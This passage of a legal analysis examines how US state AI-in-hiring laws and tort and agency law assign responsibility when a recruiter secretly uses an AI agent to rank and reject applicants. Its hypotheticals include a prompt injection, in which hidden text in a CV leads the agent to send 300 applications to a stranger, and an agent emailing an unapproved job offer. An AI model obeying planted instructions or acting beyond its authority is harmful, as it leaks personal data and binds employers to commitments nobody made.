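| Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 | A deployer: an employer that "puts into use" the technology | Technology whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision |
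| Texas, Responsible AI Governance Act | A deployer: anyone who deploys an AI system for use in Texas | Certain banned purposes, including intentional unlawful discrimination |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | An employer, generally with at least one employee in Illinois | AI with a discriminatory effect in employment, and failure to give notice that AI is in use |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | An employer or employment agency | Tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion in hiring or promotion |
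| California, civil rights rules | An employer with at least five employees, and its agents | Automated systems that discriminate in employment |
| California, privacy rules | A business above one of three size thresholds | Technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making |

In California's civil rights rules, an "agent" is a person or company that does an employer's work for it, such as a recruitment company that screens applicants. The term does not refer to AI agents. None of the laws in the table has a special definition for deployers of AI agents, so they apply to an AI agent if it does something they cover.

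Colorado's definition of "deployer" is partly circular because the statute doesn't define "deploys". The law firm Davis Polk describes a deployer as "simply anyone that deploys" a covered tool. An amendment to the 2024 bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Second Reading Amendment L 003* (2024), had defined "deploy" as using a high-risk AI system. Draft rules from August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would similarly define it as using a covered tool in a way that materially influences a consequential decision.

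This wording has no equivalent of the phrase "under its authority" in the EU definition. A lawyer in Denver therefore has to decide only whether the recruiter's firm used her agent, not whether the firm assumed responsibility for it.

Colorado also has no exemption for small firms. The 2024 law had a partial one for deployers with fewer than 50 employees, but that law never took effect, and its replacement doesn't include the exemption (Braidwood, 2026, *Colorado's AI Act was repealed and replaced by SB 26-189*). The new law also covers non-profits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), so a charity with four staff could be a deployer if one of them used an agent to choose a new employee.

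California's privacy rules exclude many such employers. According to Zweifel-Keegan, they apply only to businesses that have about $28 million in annual revenue, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. The recruiter's 200-person firm would reach the revenue threshold if its annual revenue averaged $140,000 per employee.

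### Which of the recruiter's tasks count

Colorado excludes tools that an individual uses "solely" to summarise, organise, translate, draft or route information for human review of administrative processing. It also excludes routine business processes, such as scheduling and communicating decisions, if they don't materially influence who gets a job. An agent that only drafts the recruiter's emails should fall outside the law, and one that sends a rejection after she has chosen the candidate herself probably should too. The exclusion no longer applies when she asks the same agent to rank applicants, because the statute lists ranking among the ways an output can affect a decision.

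A separate exclusion covers chatbots and similar technology that gives consumers information, provided that an acceptable use policy prohibits anyone from using its output in consequential decisions and nobody has configured or intended the technology for such decisions. Even if a firm's ban on AI tools counted as such a policy, the exclusion would not apply, because the recruiter has configured or intended the technology for that use.

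The Colorado Department of Law proposed two tests for "materially influence" in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). The first covers any output with a more than trivial effect on the decision, while the second covers only outputs that are a substantial factor in it. By October the department had chosen the substantial-factor test, according to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby.

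The October draft keeps a presumption that an output influenced the decision if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it. An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence such as an independent review of other substantial information. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, since a trained reviewer may independently reach the same conclusion as the tool. The objection has some merit for obviously unsuitable applicants, whom most recruiters and agents would reject. But a firm that doesn't know about the agent will also struggle to rebut the presumption, unless its ordinary hiring records show that somebody assessed the original application.

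California's privacy rules set a higher threshold, because they apply only if the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan says a human is involved only if they can interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules can therefore apply if the recruiter lets the agent reject people automatically, but they don't apply if she reads every application and can overrule the ranking. New York City's rules also depend on how she uses the output, because they cover a tool whose score is the only criterion, outweighs every other criterion or overrides a human conclusion.

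As in the EU, a firm can't work out its duties from a list of installed software alone. It also has to know how carefully the recruiter checks the results, and in variant C only she knows this.

### Whether an individual employee can be the regulated person

An individual can be a "person" under Colorado's law, but a deployer must also be doing business in Colorado. An employee ordinarily works in her employer's business and doesn't have one of her own, which suggests that she isn't the deployer. The human review provisions also suggest this, because they require the deployer to designate an individual with authority to approve or override the decision. A recruiter acting alone could designate only herself, and she might not have that authority.

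The law's passage on penalties probably doesn't reach her, though it is one argument for the opposite view. It makes a violation a deceptive trade practice when a person commits it in the course of their "business, vocation, or occupation". Recruiting is certainly her occupation, but the passage sets out how the state punishes violations and doesn't turn people who aren't deployers into deployers.

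Texas law comes closest to treating the recruiter as a deployer. Its definition covers anyone who deploys an AI system for use in the state, and the Act applies even to people who have no business of their own. However, the Act requires little of private deployers beyond not deploying AI for banned purposes, so the recruiter wouldn't have to write assessments or notify applicants.

Illinois's HB 3773 applies to employers and New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies, and the recruiter is neither. The law firm Ogletree Deakins describes Connecticut's deployer as an employer too. The recruiter also can't be the regulated person under California's privacy rules, because no ordinary employee has the revenue or customer data of a covered business.

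California's civil rights rules are harder to apply. They treat an employer's agent as an employer, and the recruiter acts on the firm's behalf. But in *Reno v. Baird* (1998), the California Supreme Court held that individual supervisors aren't personally liable for discrimination under the state's employment law. The broad definition of employer therefore matters more for outside companies that screen applicants than for employees.

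### Whether the employer has to know about the agent

Colorado's definition of a deployer doesn't mention knowledge, approval or choice. The omission looks deliberate, because the law protects other parties who are unaware of a use but gives deployers no similar protection. The section that defines deployers excludes people who make a component if someone integrates it into a covered tool without their "actual knowledge". Some of a developer's duties begin when it becomes aware that others are using its tool for consequential decisions.

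The draft rules also give little leeway to employers that don't understand their tools. Under the August draft, a deployer breaks the law's disclosure rules if it can't explain how the tool influenced a decision or the principal reasons for an adverse outcome. The law firm Fisher Phillips summarises this as "Ignorance Won't Save Employers". Crenshaw reports that the October draft goes further and presumes that deployers know the sources of the information their vendors use. Both provisions seem to be written for employers that bought a tool and failed to ask enough about it, and they offer little direct guidance on employers that don't know they have one.

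Knowledge does matter once the state considers enforcement. The attorney general must normally give a deployer 60 days to correct a violation that can be corrected, but not if the deployer violated the law knowingly or repeatedly. A firm that didn't know about the agent hasn't violated the law knowingly, but it may have violated it repeatedly if the agent rejected 40 people and none of them received a notice. Crenshaw wants the rules to clarify that "repeated" refers to systemic or uncorrected failures, not isolated errors. That change would help a firm that stopped using the agent and notified the applicants as soon as it found out.

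In Texas, a firm's liability depends largely on whether it knew about the agent. A deployer is liable only if it intended to discriminate, and a discriminatory effect alone doesn't prove intent. A firm can hardly intend to discriminate through an agent it doesn't know about, unless a court attributes the recruiter's intent to the firm. In Illinois, by contrast, an employer can be liable for using AI that has a discriminatory effect, even if it didn't intend to discriminate.

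### Whether one employee's use counts as the firm's

None of these laws has an express rule on employees who use AI without permission. In Colorado, the best evidence is an insurance example in the August draft. An insurer hires an outside administrator to handle claims, and the administrator uses a covered tool to deny one. The insurer must send the disclosure, although it didn't operate the tool. The example doesn't specify whether the insurer chose the tool or knew about it. The insurer seems to be responsible because the denied claim was against it.

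If a firm can be the deployer of a tool that its contractor runs, it should more easily count as the deployer of a tool that its own employee runs. The recruiter rejects applicants for the firm as part of her job, and her rejections take effect because the firm gave her that power. The US Supreme Court used similar reasoning in a discrimination case, *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth* (1998). It treated a supervisor's decision to hire or fire someone as the employer's own act, because only the employer's authority makes such a decision possible.

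The firm could answer that "deploys" means more than "benefits from". In ordinary English, an organisation that deploys a tool has decided to introduce it, and this firm decided against it. The argument is reasonable while the statute leaves the word undefined, but it would weaken if the final rules define deploying as using a tool, since a company can use a tool only through its staff. In variant C, the firm is therefore more likely to be the deployer in Colorado than in the EU, where the European Commission's guidance emphasises the decision to deploy.

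Connecticut's wording gives the firm a slightly better argument, because putting something into use sounds like a single decision to begin, and the recruiter made that decision. The date of her decision also matters in Connecticut. An agent she first ran in September 2027 might fall outside the state's rules, while Colorado's law applies to every covered decision from January 2027 onwards, no matter when the agent was installed.

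### Assembling an agent in Colorado

In the EU, a recruiter or firm that assembles an agent for ranking applicants may become its provider. Colorado's nearest equivalent is the developer, which includes anyone who intentionally and substantially modifies a tool so that it becomes a covered ADMT. But the definition excludes anyone who develops and uses a tool for internal purposes and doesn't make it available to others for consequential decisions. So a firm whose recruiter connects OpenClaw to a model would normally be only a deployer and wouldn't have a developer's duty to write documentation.

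The firm is unlikely to receive any documentation either. Colorado requires developers to provide it only for uses they marketed, configured, contracted or licensed the tool for, and LexBlog describes a similar limit in Connecticut that is particularly relevant to vendors of multipurpose tools. OpenClaw's maintainers offer a general-purpose framework, so they probably don't have to give the recruiter's firm documentation under either law.

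Colorado makes some allowance for this. After rejecting someone, a deployer must offer them the tool's name, version and developer, and the types of personal data the tool used, but only to the extent that the developer gives the deployer the necessary information. The deployer must also explain the main reasons for the rejection, and the August draft makes no such allowance there. An employer that can't get those reasons from a self-assembled agent would have to stop using it to rank people.

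### Duties tied to outcomes and duties tied to systems

Much of the uncertainty about deployers comes from duties tied to a particular system. New York City requires an independent bias audit within the year before an employer uses a covered tool. California's privacy rules require a business to give notice by the time it collects the information, explaining how the technology works and what role people play in the decision. Colorado requires a notice before the tool influences a decision and a fuller disclosure within 30 days of an adverse outcome. No one can meet these duties, or most of the EU's duties for deployers of high-risk systems, without knowing that the system exists.

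A public notice can fulfil Colorado's duty to inform people in advance. A firm could say on its careers page that it may use ADMT in hiring, and this might cover an agent it didn't know about. But it's doubtful whether "may use" is enough, because the statute requires notice that the deployer "used or will use" such a tool. The firm also couldn't send the later disclosure without finding out what the agent had done.

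Laws that forbid an outcome are simpler to apply. If the recruiter's agent ranks women below equally qualified men and the firm rejects them, a court can compare the applicants and examine the firm's reasons without deciding who installed the agent, whose laptop it ran on or whether the IT department had approved it. The firm would face much the same claim if the recruiter had ranked the applicants by hand. Colorado's new law preserves these discrimination claims and adds that using ADMT is no defence to them. It also requires courts to divide fault between deployers and developers, but a developer is liable only for uses it intended, marketed, configured or contracted for. With a general-purpose framework, nearly all the fault would fall on the deployer.

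Connecticut's provisions against discrimination took effect in October 2026, a year before its disclosure rules, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Connecticut's Workplace AI Law Is Now Enacted*. During that year, an employer can be liable for a biased result even though it does not yet have to identify or describe the AI system that produced it.

One Illinois statute bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and requires them to give notice when they use AI for decisions such as hiring. A firm that doesn't know an employee is using an agent for these decisions can comply with the ban if the agent has no discriminatory effect, but it will fail to give the notice.

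Texas also forbids discrimination, but only when it is intentional. A court would therefore have to decide whose intention counts, which is close to asking who deployed the agent. A rule about outcomes avoids the deployer question only if it applies to the employer and doesn't require intent.

Outcome rules, though, usually help only applicants who suspect discrimination and can prove it. Suppose the agent misses the degree on a qualified engineer's CV and rejects her. The error isn't necessarily discriminatory, so civil rights law may give her no remedy. Under Colorado's system-based rules, she would have the right to learn that a tool had influenced the decision, correct the error, and ask for a human to reconsider where commercially reasonable. Those rights would help her more than a discrimination claim, but only if someone at the firm knew about the agent and told her.

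Other claims don't depend on the definition of a deployer either. Tort law has its own rules on when an employer is liable for an employee's mistakes, and California's AB 316 prevents defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

### The five variants

The table assumes that the agent ranks and rejects applicants, that Colorado's law has taken effect and that the final rules resemble the drafts.

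| Variant | Deployer in Colorado | Who answers for discrimination in Illinois or California |
|---|---|---|
| A: the firm approved the agent | Firm, probably even if she uses it for more than the firm approved | Firm |
| B: her manager knows and says nothing | Firm | Firm |
| C: a written policy bans such tools | Probably the firm | Firm |
| D: her own laptop and account, with work data | Probably the firm | Firm |
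| E: she is a freelancer | Firm, freelancer or both | Firm for its own hiring decisions; in California possibly the freelancer too |

In variant A, the limits of the firm's approval matter less than in the EU. Even if the firm approved the agent only for email and the employee used it for ranking, Colorado's definition depends on use, and the rejections are still the firm's. In variant B, the manager's silence matters mainly for enforcement. If she knows that the agent ranks applicants and that nobody has told them, the attorney general could treat the firm's violation as knowing and refuse it time to correct the problem.

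In variant C, the firm's position depends on arguing that it never deployed the tool. That argument might succeed against Colorado's notice duties, but it wouldn't help against a discrimination claim, because the firm still rejected the applicant. Variant D is almost the same, since none of the definitions depends on who owns the computer or pays for the model.

Variant E is the least settled. The freelancer does business in Colorado and uses the tool, so she fits the definition of a deployer better than any employee does. But the insurance example suggests that the firm has to notify the applicants. In August, the Colorado Department of Law acknowledged that the statute doesn't explicitly address deployers that don't operate the tool themselves. It asked the public who should be responsible when a staffing agency runs the tool and an employer relies on the output, and whether the answer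 should change if the agency deals with the applicants directly. A sensible rule would make the firm responsible for the disclosure and require the freelancer to supply the information for it.

In California, the freelancer could count as the firm's agent and therefore as an employer. The state's Supreme Court accepted direct liability for such agents in *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group* (2023), but it was considering business entities with at least five employees, so a freelancer who works alone may be outside the rule.

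California's privacy rules put the duties on the firm in variants A to D if it exceeds a size threshold and nobody properly reviews the agent's decisions. Under the rules, a firm doesn't have to let applicants opt out of a tool that only assesses their ability to do the job and doesn't discriminate unlawfully. A firm that had never examined the agent would find it hard to show that it met those conditions.

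### Federal pre-emption

Federal law can displace, or pre-empt, state law, but as of early December 2026, Congress hasn't passed a statute that displaces the state rules on AI in hiring. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, and Lowenstein Sandler thinks it has complicated the position in Colorado. An executive order can direct federal agencies to challenge state laws in court or put pressure on the states in other ways, but it can't repeal a state statute.

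Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal attempt at pre-emption since that month. EPIC's claim about the president is well founded, but its claim about agencies is too broad, because an agency can sometimes override state law if Congress has given it the power to do so. To displace Colorado's law, an agency would need such a power over employers' use of AI.

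Congress could pre-empt state laws more directly. In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan produced a draft bill that would do so for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the bill as targeting state laws on AI development. That wording covers laws aimed at frontier developers more clearly than laws on how employers use AI. Colorado's documentation duties for developers might be at risk, but its notice duties for deployers would probably survive.

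The Democrats' victory in the November midterms makes a new federal law more likely, but it is unclear which laws it would override. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. If that standard overrode state laws specific to AI, the recruiter's firm might no longer have to notify applicants in Colorado or audit its tools in New York City. General discrimination law would probably still apply, since it covers hiring decisions whether or not anyone used AI to make them.

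## When the employer pays for harm done by an employee's agent

A court can order the recruiter's firm to pay for harm without deciding who deployed her agent. As *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) points out, the AI Act imposes duties in advance of any harm and has no civil liability rules. People who suffer harm have to rely on other law, mainly contract, data protection and tort (the law of wrongs for which a victim can claim compensation). The deployer's duties may still matter as evidence, because a firm that neglected them will struggle to show that it was careful.

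In the earlier example, the recruiter's agent rejects a qualified engineer because it misses her degree. Suppose the agent also forwards 300 applications to a stranger because the model mistakes hidden text in his CV for an instruction. The engineer and the 300 applicants have very different chances of compensation.

### Whether anyone has committed a wrong

Vicarious liability makes an employer responsible for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was not at fault. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes it as secondary, because one person is responsible for what another has done. The firm is therefore vicariously liable only if the recruiter or another employee has committed a wrong.

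Overlooking a degree usually isn't a tort. In *Kapfunde v Abbey National* (1998), the English Court of Appeal held that a doctor who assessed a job applicant's health for a bank owed the applicant no duty of care. A recruiter who misreads a CV probably doesn't owe the applicant a duty of care either. The engineer's loss is also purely economic, and Herbosch (2025) notes in *Liability for AI Agents* that negligence law sometimes limits compensation for such losses.

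She has a better claim if the rejection was discriminatory or breached data protection law. Britain's Equality Act 2010 treats anything an employee does in the course of employment as also done by the employer, even if the employer didn't know or approve. The employer has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent the discrimination. A ban on AI agents could support that defence, though probably only if the firm enforced it.

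The applicants whose data leaked have more options, but their claims aren't certain to succeed. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), the English High Court struck out claims for breach of confidence and misuse of private information against a retailer whose systems hackers had attacked, because both claims require a positive act by the defendant and failing to keep hackers out wasn't one. The recruiter's firm would say that it too was tricked. The applicants could answer that nobody broke in, since an agent working for the recruiter sent the files. The applicants' argument seems better, but a court would have to accept that the agent's message was the recruiter's act. In the EU, a GDPR claim against the firm as controller would avoid this problem.

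### Acts within the scope of employment

In law, an agent is a person who acts on someone else's behalf, so the recruiter is herself an agent of the firm. US courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Under Section 7.07, in *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an employer is liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of employment. An employee is within that scope when she performs assigned work or does something subject to the employer's control, but not when she acts independently without intending to serve any of the employer's purposes.

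Sorting applications is the recruiter's assigned work, and she runs the agent to do it. She may also want to go home early, but that doesn't matter as long as she means to serve some purpose of the firm. So both the rejection and the leak are probably within the scope of her employment.

Some US courts apply an older test. In *Trump v. Carroll*, the D.C. Court of Appeals confirmed that the District of Columbia generally follows section 228 of the previous Restatement. According to Employer-Employee Law's *Section 23 Restatement (Second) of Agency* (2008), this test also requires the act to fall substantially within authorised limits of time and place. In variant D, where the agent runs on the recruiter's own laptop, the firm could argue that an agent working at her home at two in the morning is outside those limits. The argument is weak if the firm lets people work from home. It is weaker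 still under the newer test. According to Employer-Employee Law's *Section 24 Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2008), that test focuses simply on assigned work and the employer's control.

The freelancer in variant E is usually not an employee for this purpose. Under section 7.07, an employee is someone whose manner and means of work the employer controls or has the right to control. The result is similar in English law. In *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank wasn't vicariously liable for sexual assaults by a self-employed doctor who had examined its job applicants. A firm that lets a freelancer choose her own methods would generally have to pay only for its own carelessness, for example in choosing her.

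### The Morrisons payroll leak

The best-known English case on rogue employees is the UK Supreme Court's *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020). Andrew Skelton, a senior auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons, bore a grudge over a verbal warning. In November 2013, Morrisons gave him payroll data on about 126,000 employees to pass on to its external auditors. He did so, but also copied the data to a personal USB stick. In January 2014, he posted the details of almost 99,000 employees online from home, using a false email account he had set up to frame a colleague. He later went to prison, and 9,263 current and former employees sued Morrisons.

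Two lower courts held Morrisons vicariously liable, partly because an unbroken chain of events linked the task to the leak. The UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed them. The test is whether the wrong was so closely connected with what the employee was authorised to do that a court may "fairly and properly" regard it as done in the ordinary course of employment. Skelton's job gave him the opportunity to leak the data, but that isn't enough. He was pursuing a personal vendetta against Morrisons, not furthering its business.

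Morrisons won, but the court's reasoning would count against the recruiter's firm, because she has no grudge and the leak happens while her agent is doing the firm's hiring. Thakerar (2020) and a co-author concluded the day after the judgment that employers still have little room to escape liability for data breaches by staff, unless the employee was vindictive.

According to Employment Cases Update's *Wm Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants [2020] UKSC 12*, the court also held that data protection law doesn't prevent an employer from being vicariously liable for an employee who has become a data controller in his own right, provided he acted in the course of employment. Morrisons had already won on other grounds, so this holding wasn't necessary to the result. It would make it harder for a British firm to avoid liability by arguing that the recruiter had become the controller of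 the applicants' data.

### Why breaking a ban is not enough

In variant C, the firm will say that it had forbidden what caused the harm. The same defence failed in *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), where a bus driver obstructed and overturned a rival's bus despite his employer's written instructions not to race or obstruct other buses. The company was still liable because he was doing its business, though badly. In *Rose v Plenty* (1976), a milkman let a 13-year-old boy help on his round, which his employer had prohibited. The milkman's careless driving injured the boy, and the dairy had to pay.

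English judges distinguish rules about what an employee is hired to do from rules about how to do it. An employee who breaks a rule about how to do the job is normally still acting within the job. A ban on AI agents is that sort of rule, since it limits which tools the recruiter may use for a task that remains hers. Lord Nicholls explained, in a passage the UK Supreme Court quoted with approval in the Morrisons case, that businesses should expect the people acting for them sometimes to "exceed the bounds of their authority or even defy express instructions". It is fairer for the business to bear that risk than to leave the victim with a claim of doubtful value against one employee. If a ban were a complete defence, every employer could avoid liability by forbidding its staff to be careless.

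The defence is stronger if the firm restricts the task itself. Suppose only managers may reject applicants, and the recruiter's job is to book interviews. If her agent rejects people anyway, the firm can argue that she took on work it never gave her. But rejecting applicants is closely related to booking their interviews, and a court might find the connection close enough to hold the firm liable.

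It also isn't enough that the employee was doing the kind of work they were hired to do. In *Kooragang Investments v Richardson & Wrench* (1982), an employed property valuer carried out a careless valuation without his employer's authority and not on its behalf, and the employer wasn't liable. Similarly, the firm wouldn't normally be liable if the recruiter used the agent to rank candidates for a friend's company.

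In France, an employer avoids liability only if the employee acted outside her functions, without authorisation and for purposes unrelated to her job. All three conditions must be met, so the missing authorisation in variant C wouldn't release the firm from liability. German tort law gives the firm a better chance, because section 831 of the Civil Code lets an employer avoid liability by proving that it chose and supervised the employee with due care. A firm that had trained its recruiters and checked their computers might succeed, but a sentence in the staff handbook would hardly be enough.

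### Careless supervision

The firm can also be liable for its own negligence. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) explains that, under section 7.05 of the Restatement, a principal is liable for harm caused by its carelessness in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. The harm must be foreseeable. H2O, an open casebook platform, gives the example of hiring someone to deliver pizza while knowing that he likes to drive blindfolded.

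A claim that the firm itself was careless matters most when the recruiter acts for herself, for instance by having the agent collect applicants' details to sell. A vicarious liability claim would probably fail there, but the firm might still have been careless in giving her unlimited access to the mailbox. Carelessness is harder to prove than vicarious liability because the applicants need evidence about the firm's own conduct. In the Morrisons case, the trial judge rejected every allegation that the company itself was at fault.

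How much care the firm has to take depends partly on cost. US courts sometimes use the Learned Hand formula, named after an American judge, under which a precaution is required if its burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

If blocking unapproved programs from the mailbox costs €2,000 a year and prevents a 2% annual chance of a €300,000 leak, the firm should block them, because the expected loss is €6,000 a year. Monitoring every keystroke for €50,000 would cost more than the loss it could prevent. These figures are hypothetical, and real firms rarely know the probability, but comparing cost with expected loss shows why it is easier to demand a cheap restriction on the mailbox than constant surveillance.

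A ban can count against the firm here because it is evidence that the firm recognised the danger. If managers then ignored signs that people were using agents, the firm can't easily claim that the leak was unforeseeable. The applicants' case is stronger still in variant B, where the employee's manager knows about the agent and says nothing. The engineer would gain little from this route in either variant, because her loss is still purely economic.

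### Promises the agent makes

Suppose the agent also emails a candidate a job offer at €70,000 a year, which nobody at the firm approved, and she resigns from her current post. The candidate could rely on apparent authority, which under the Restatement exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone may act for the principal and the belief is "traceable to the principal's manifestations". The firm gave the recruiter her job title and the mailbox, so a candidate who receives an offer from that address has good reason to believe it.

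The ban doesn't change this unless the candidate knew about it. Under section 3.11, taking away a person's actual authority doesn't by itself end her apparent authority. An unusual offer would be different, since no candidate could reasonably believe that a junior recruiter is allowed to promise shares worth a million euros.

The outcome is less clear if the email discloses that an AI system wrote it. A firm could argue that people know such systems make mistakes, but a firm that lets one answer from its official address also invites people to rely on it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after the chatbot on its website gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But Air Canada, unlike the recruiter's firm,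 had chosen to use the AI system.

*Acting with AI* (2026) focuses on the person who gave the instruction. In its example, a user asks an agent to arrange speaking engagements, and the agent agrees to a five-figure sponsorship payment. The paper would make the user's liability depend on whether the user controlled or knowingly approved the means the agent used. The developer, tool provider or deployer may also be responsible for omitting spending caps or confirmation steps. This is a sensible way to divide the loss among those who built and ran the agent, but it is less helpful to the candidate, who could not have known what the recruiter had approved.

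### What the recruiter has to pay herself

Working for the firm doesn't protect the recruiter from personal liability in the United States. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites section 7.01 of the Restatement, under which an employee remains liable for her own torts even when she acted within the scope of employment and her employer is also liable. The applicants could therefore sue her, the firm or both. Most would choose the firm, which has more money and probably insurance. French law, by contrast, generally shields employees from claims by outsiders if they stayed within the limits of their task. It is debatable whether a recruiter who used a banned tool stayed within those limits.

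The ban matters more between the recruiter and the firm. Section 8.09 of the Restatement requires an agent, here the recruiter, to follow the principal's lawful instructions, so a firm that has paid the applicants may have a claim against her, and it can discipline or dismiss her. German labour courts limit such claims. An employee owes her employer nothing for slight negligence, a share of the loss for ordinary negligence, and usually all of it for gross negligence or intent. The recruiter installed the banned AI agent deliberately but didn't intend the leak, so a court would have to decide how careless she was about the risk.

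The table summarises the routes for the two accidents and assumes that the recruiter is an employee doing the firm's work.

| Route | What the claimant must show | Engineer's rejection | Leaked applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | A wrong by the recruiter in the course of her job | Only if the rejection was unlawful, for example discriminatory | Good prospects if sending the files counts as her wrong |
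| Negligent supervision | Carelessness by the firm and foreseeable harm | Unlikely, because the loss is purely economic | Possible, especially if managers knew about the agent |
| Apparent authority | A reasonable belief, traceable to the firm, that the message was authorised | Irrelevant unless the agent had promised her something | Usually irrelevant |
| Recruiter's own liability | A wrong by the recruiter | Same limits as vicarious liability | Possible in the US and UK, but she may be unable to pay |

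### When the recruiter was careful

Suppose the recruiter gave the agent narrow permissions, installed no add-ons and tested it on old applications, but it still leaked files through a weakness that nobody had described. She may have committed no legal wrong, in which case the firm would not be liable for her conduct. *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025) describes a wider gap. An AI agent's behaviour may reflect neither company policy nor any employee's intent, and because the software isn't legally an employee, the firm may escape liability.

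This is too pessimistic about agents that employees set up. A recruiter can be negligent without intending any harm, and the firm is then liable for her negligence in the ordinary way. The gap exists only if she was careful, and its size depends on what she should have foreseen. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers negligence hard to apply to users because an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, though it accepts that some are foreseeable, such as sending an email when told to. Herbosch is more optimistic about negligence law because only the category of harm must be foreseeable, not the specific harm, and with current AI systems the category generally is. A recruiter who connects an agent to a mailbox full of personal data can foresee a leak, even if she can't foresee the hidden text in one CV.

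Herbosch also argues that deployers, meaning those who choose to rely on an AI agent, should owe more care the freer and more informed their choice was. The recruiter chose the agent freely but may have understood little about it. In variant C, the firm knows nothing about the agent, so it has made no informed choice. If it counts as a deployer in this sense, the argument has the odd result that the firm would owe little care of its own. Vicarious liability keeps the firm from benefiting much from its ignorance, because that liability depends on the recruiter's carelessness, not the firm's.

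In a 2024 essay, the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI programs have no intentions, so the law should judge what they do by objective standards and hold the people and companies behind them responsible. Kolt quotes their view that nobody should get "a reduced duty of care" by substituting an AI agent for a human one. The recruiter's use of the agent is comparable to secretly asking a human assistant to sort the applications. If it would be careless to let the assistant send rejections unchecked, it is just as careless to let the software do so. The firm is then liable for her carelessness, whether or not it deployed the agent.

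### Whether to treat the AI agent as an employee

Some scholars would close the remaining gap by treating the AI agent like a worker. In 2020, Anat Lior proposed that courts treat an AI system as an agent and hold the human behind it, as the principal, strictly liable, meaning liable even without fault. This would help the applicants even if the recruiter had been careful. But the analogy doesn't settle whether the principal is the recruiter or the firm.

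Existing agency law suggests it could be the recruiter alone. Under section 3.15 of the Restatement, an agent may appoint a subagent only if she has actual or apparent authority to do so. In variant A, where the firm approved the agent, she has that authority. In variant C she doesn't, so the software would be her helper, not the firm's. The firm would still be liable if she had supervised her helper badly. In *Ricketts v Thomas Tilling* (1915), the English Court of Appeal held that a bus company could be liable when its driver sat by while the conductor drove carelessly. If she had supervised the software well, however, she would still be strictly liable under the analogy, but the firm could dispute whether it had to answer for her.

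Mihailis Diamantis proposes a different test in *Employed Algorithms* (2023). A company should answer for an algorithm as it would for an employee if it substantially controls the algorithm and substantially benefits from it. The recruiter's firm benefits from faster hiring in every variant. In variant C it has little control over the agent, although it could block the agent's access to the mailbox if it knew about the agent. Diamantis designed the test for companies that replace staff with software, and it fits an approved agent much better than a secret one.

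Deborah DeMott, the law professor who led the drafting of the Restatement, and her colleagues took a simpler view. They wrote in a comment that computer programs can't be principals or agents and are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On this view the recruiter is the employer's only agent, and her software is a tool, like a car. This is the most convincing account when an employee runs the AI agent, because courts can apply the rules on employees without inventing a legal status for the software. Its weakness is that the 300 applicants bear the loss if the recruiter used the software with reasonable care.

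Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, object to the worker analogy for another reason. They argue that the more independence lawyers attribute to software, the more companies will try to limit their liability for what "their" agents do. Kolt shares part of this concern and quotes a warning that, if liability depended on control, operators could avoid it by failing to control their programs. An employer that never looked for its employees' agents would be an extreme case of this. Under current law, though, the relevant control is the employer's control over the recruiter, which it can't easily give up.

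Kolt would instead divide liability according to each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to put it right. The firm can restrict the mailbox and has the money, so this test supports making it pay the applicants, even in variant C. The test doesn't excuse the recruiter, who can switch the agent off.

Agency law holds agents with special skills to a higher standard of care, so an AI agent built for recruitment might have to meet a higher standard than a general-purpose one. Kolt worries that this would discourage large developers from building specialised agents. The rule could also reward the recruiter for choosing OpenClaw over software designed and tested for hiring, when it should encourage the opposite choice.

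### Connecting the agent to a person

All these arguments depend on the applicants knowing whose agent harmed them. Arbel and colleagues call this the problem of "thin" identity, or how to tie every action of an AI agent to some human principal. They compare the solution to the rules that make banks identify their customers. Someone who runs an AI agent has a reason to keep its actions hard to trace, because they risk liability. In variant C, the recruiter has another reason, because she is also hiding the agent from her employer.

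Once the applicants have identified her, they can easily find the employer, because an employee has one known employer for the job in question. Vicarious liability then extends her liability to the firm. The rejection emails also come from the firm's address, so the applicants know whom to sue before they know that software was involved. They are better off than the victims in Arbel and colleagues' main example, in which agents from several companies together break into a neighbour's network and then disappear.

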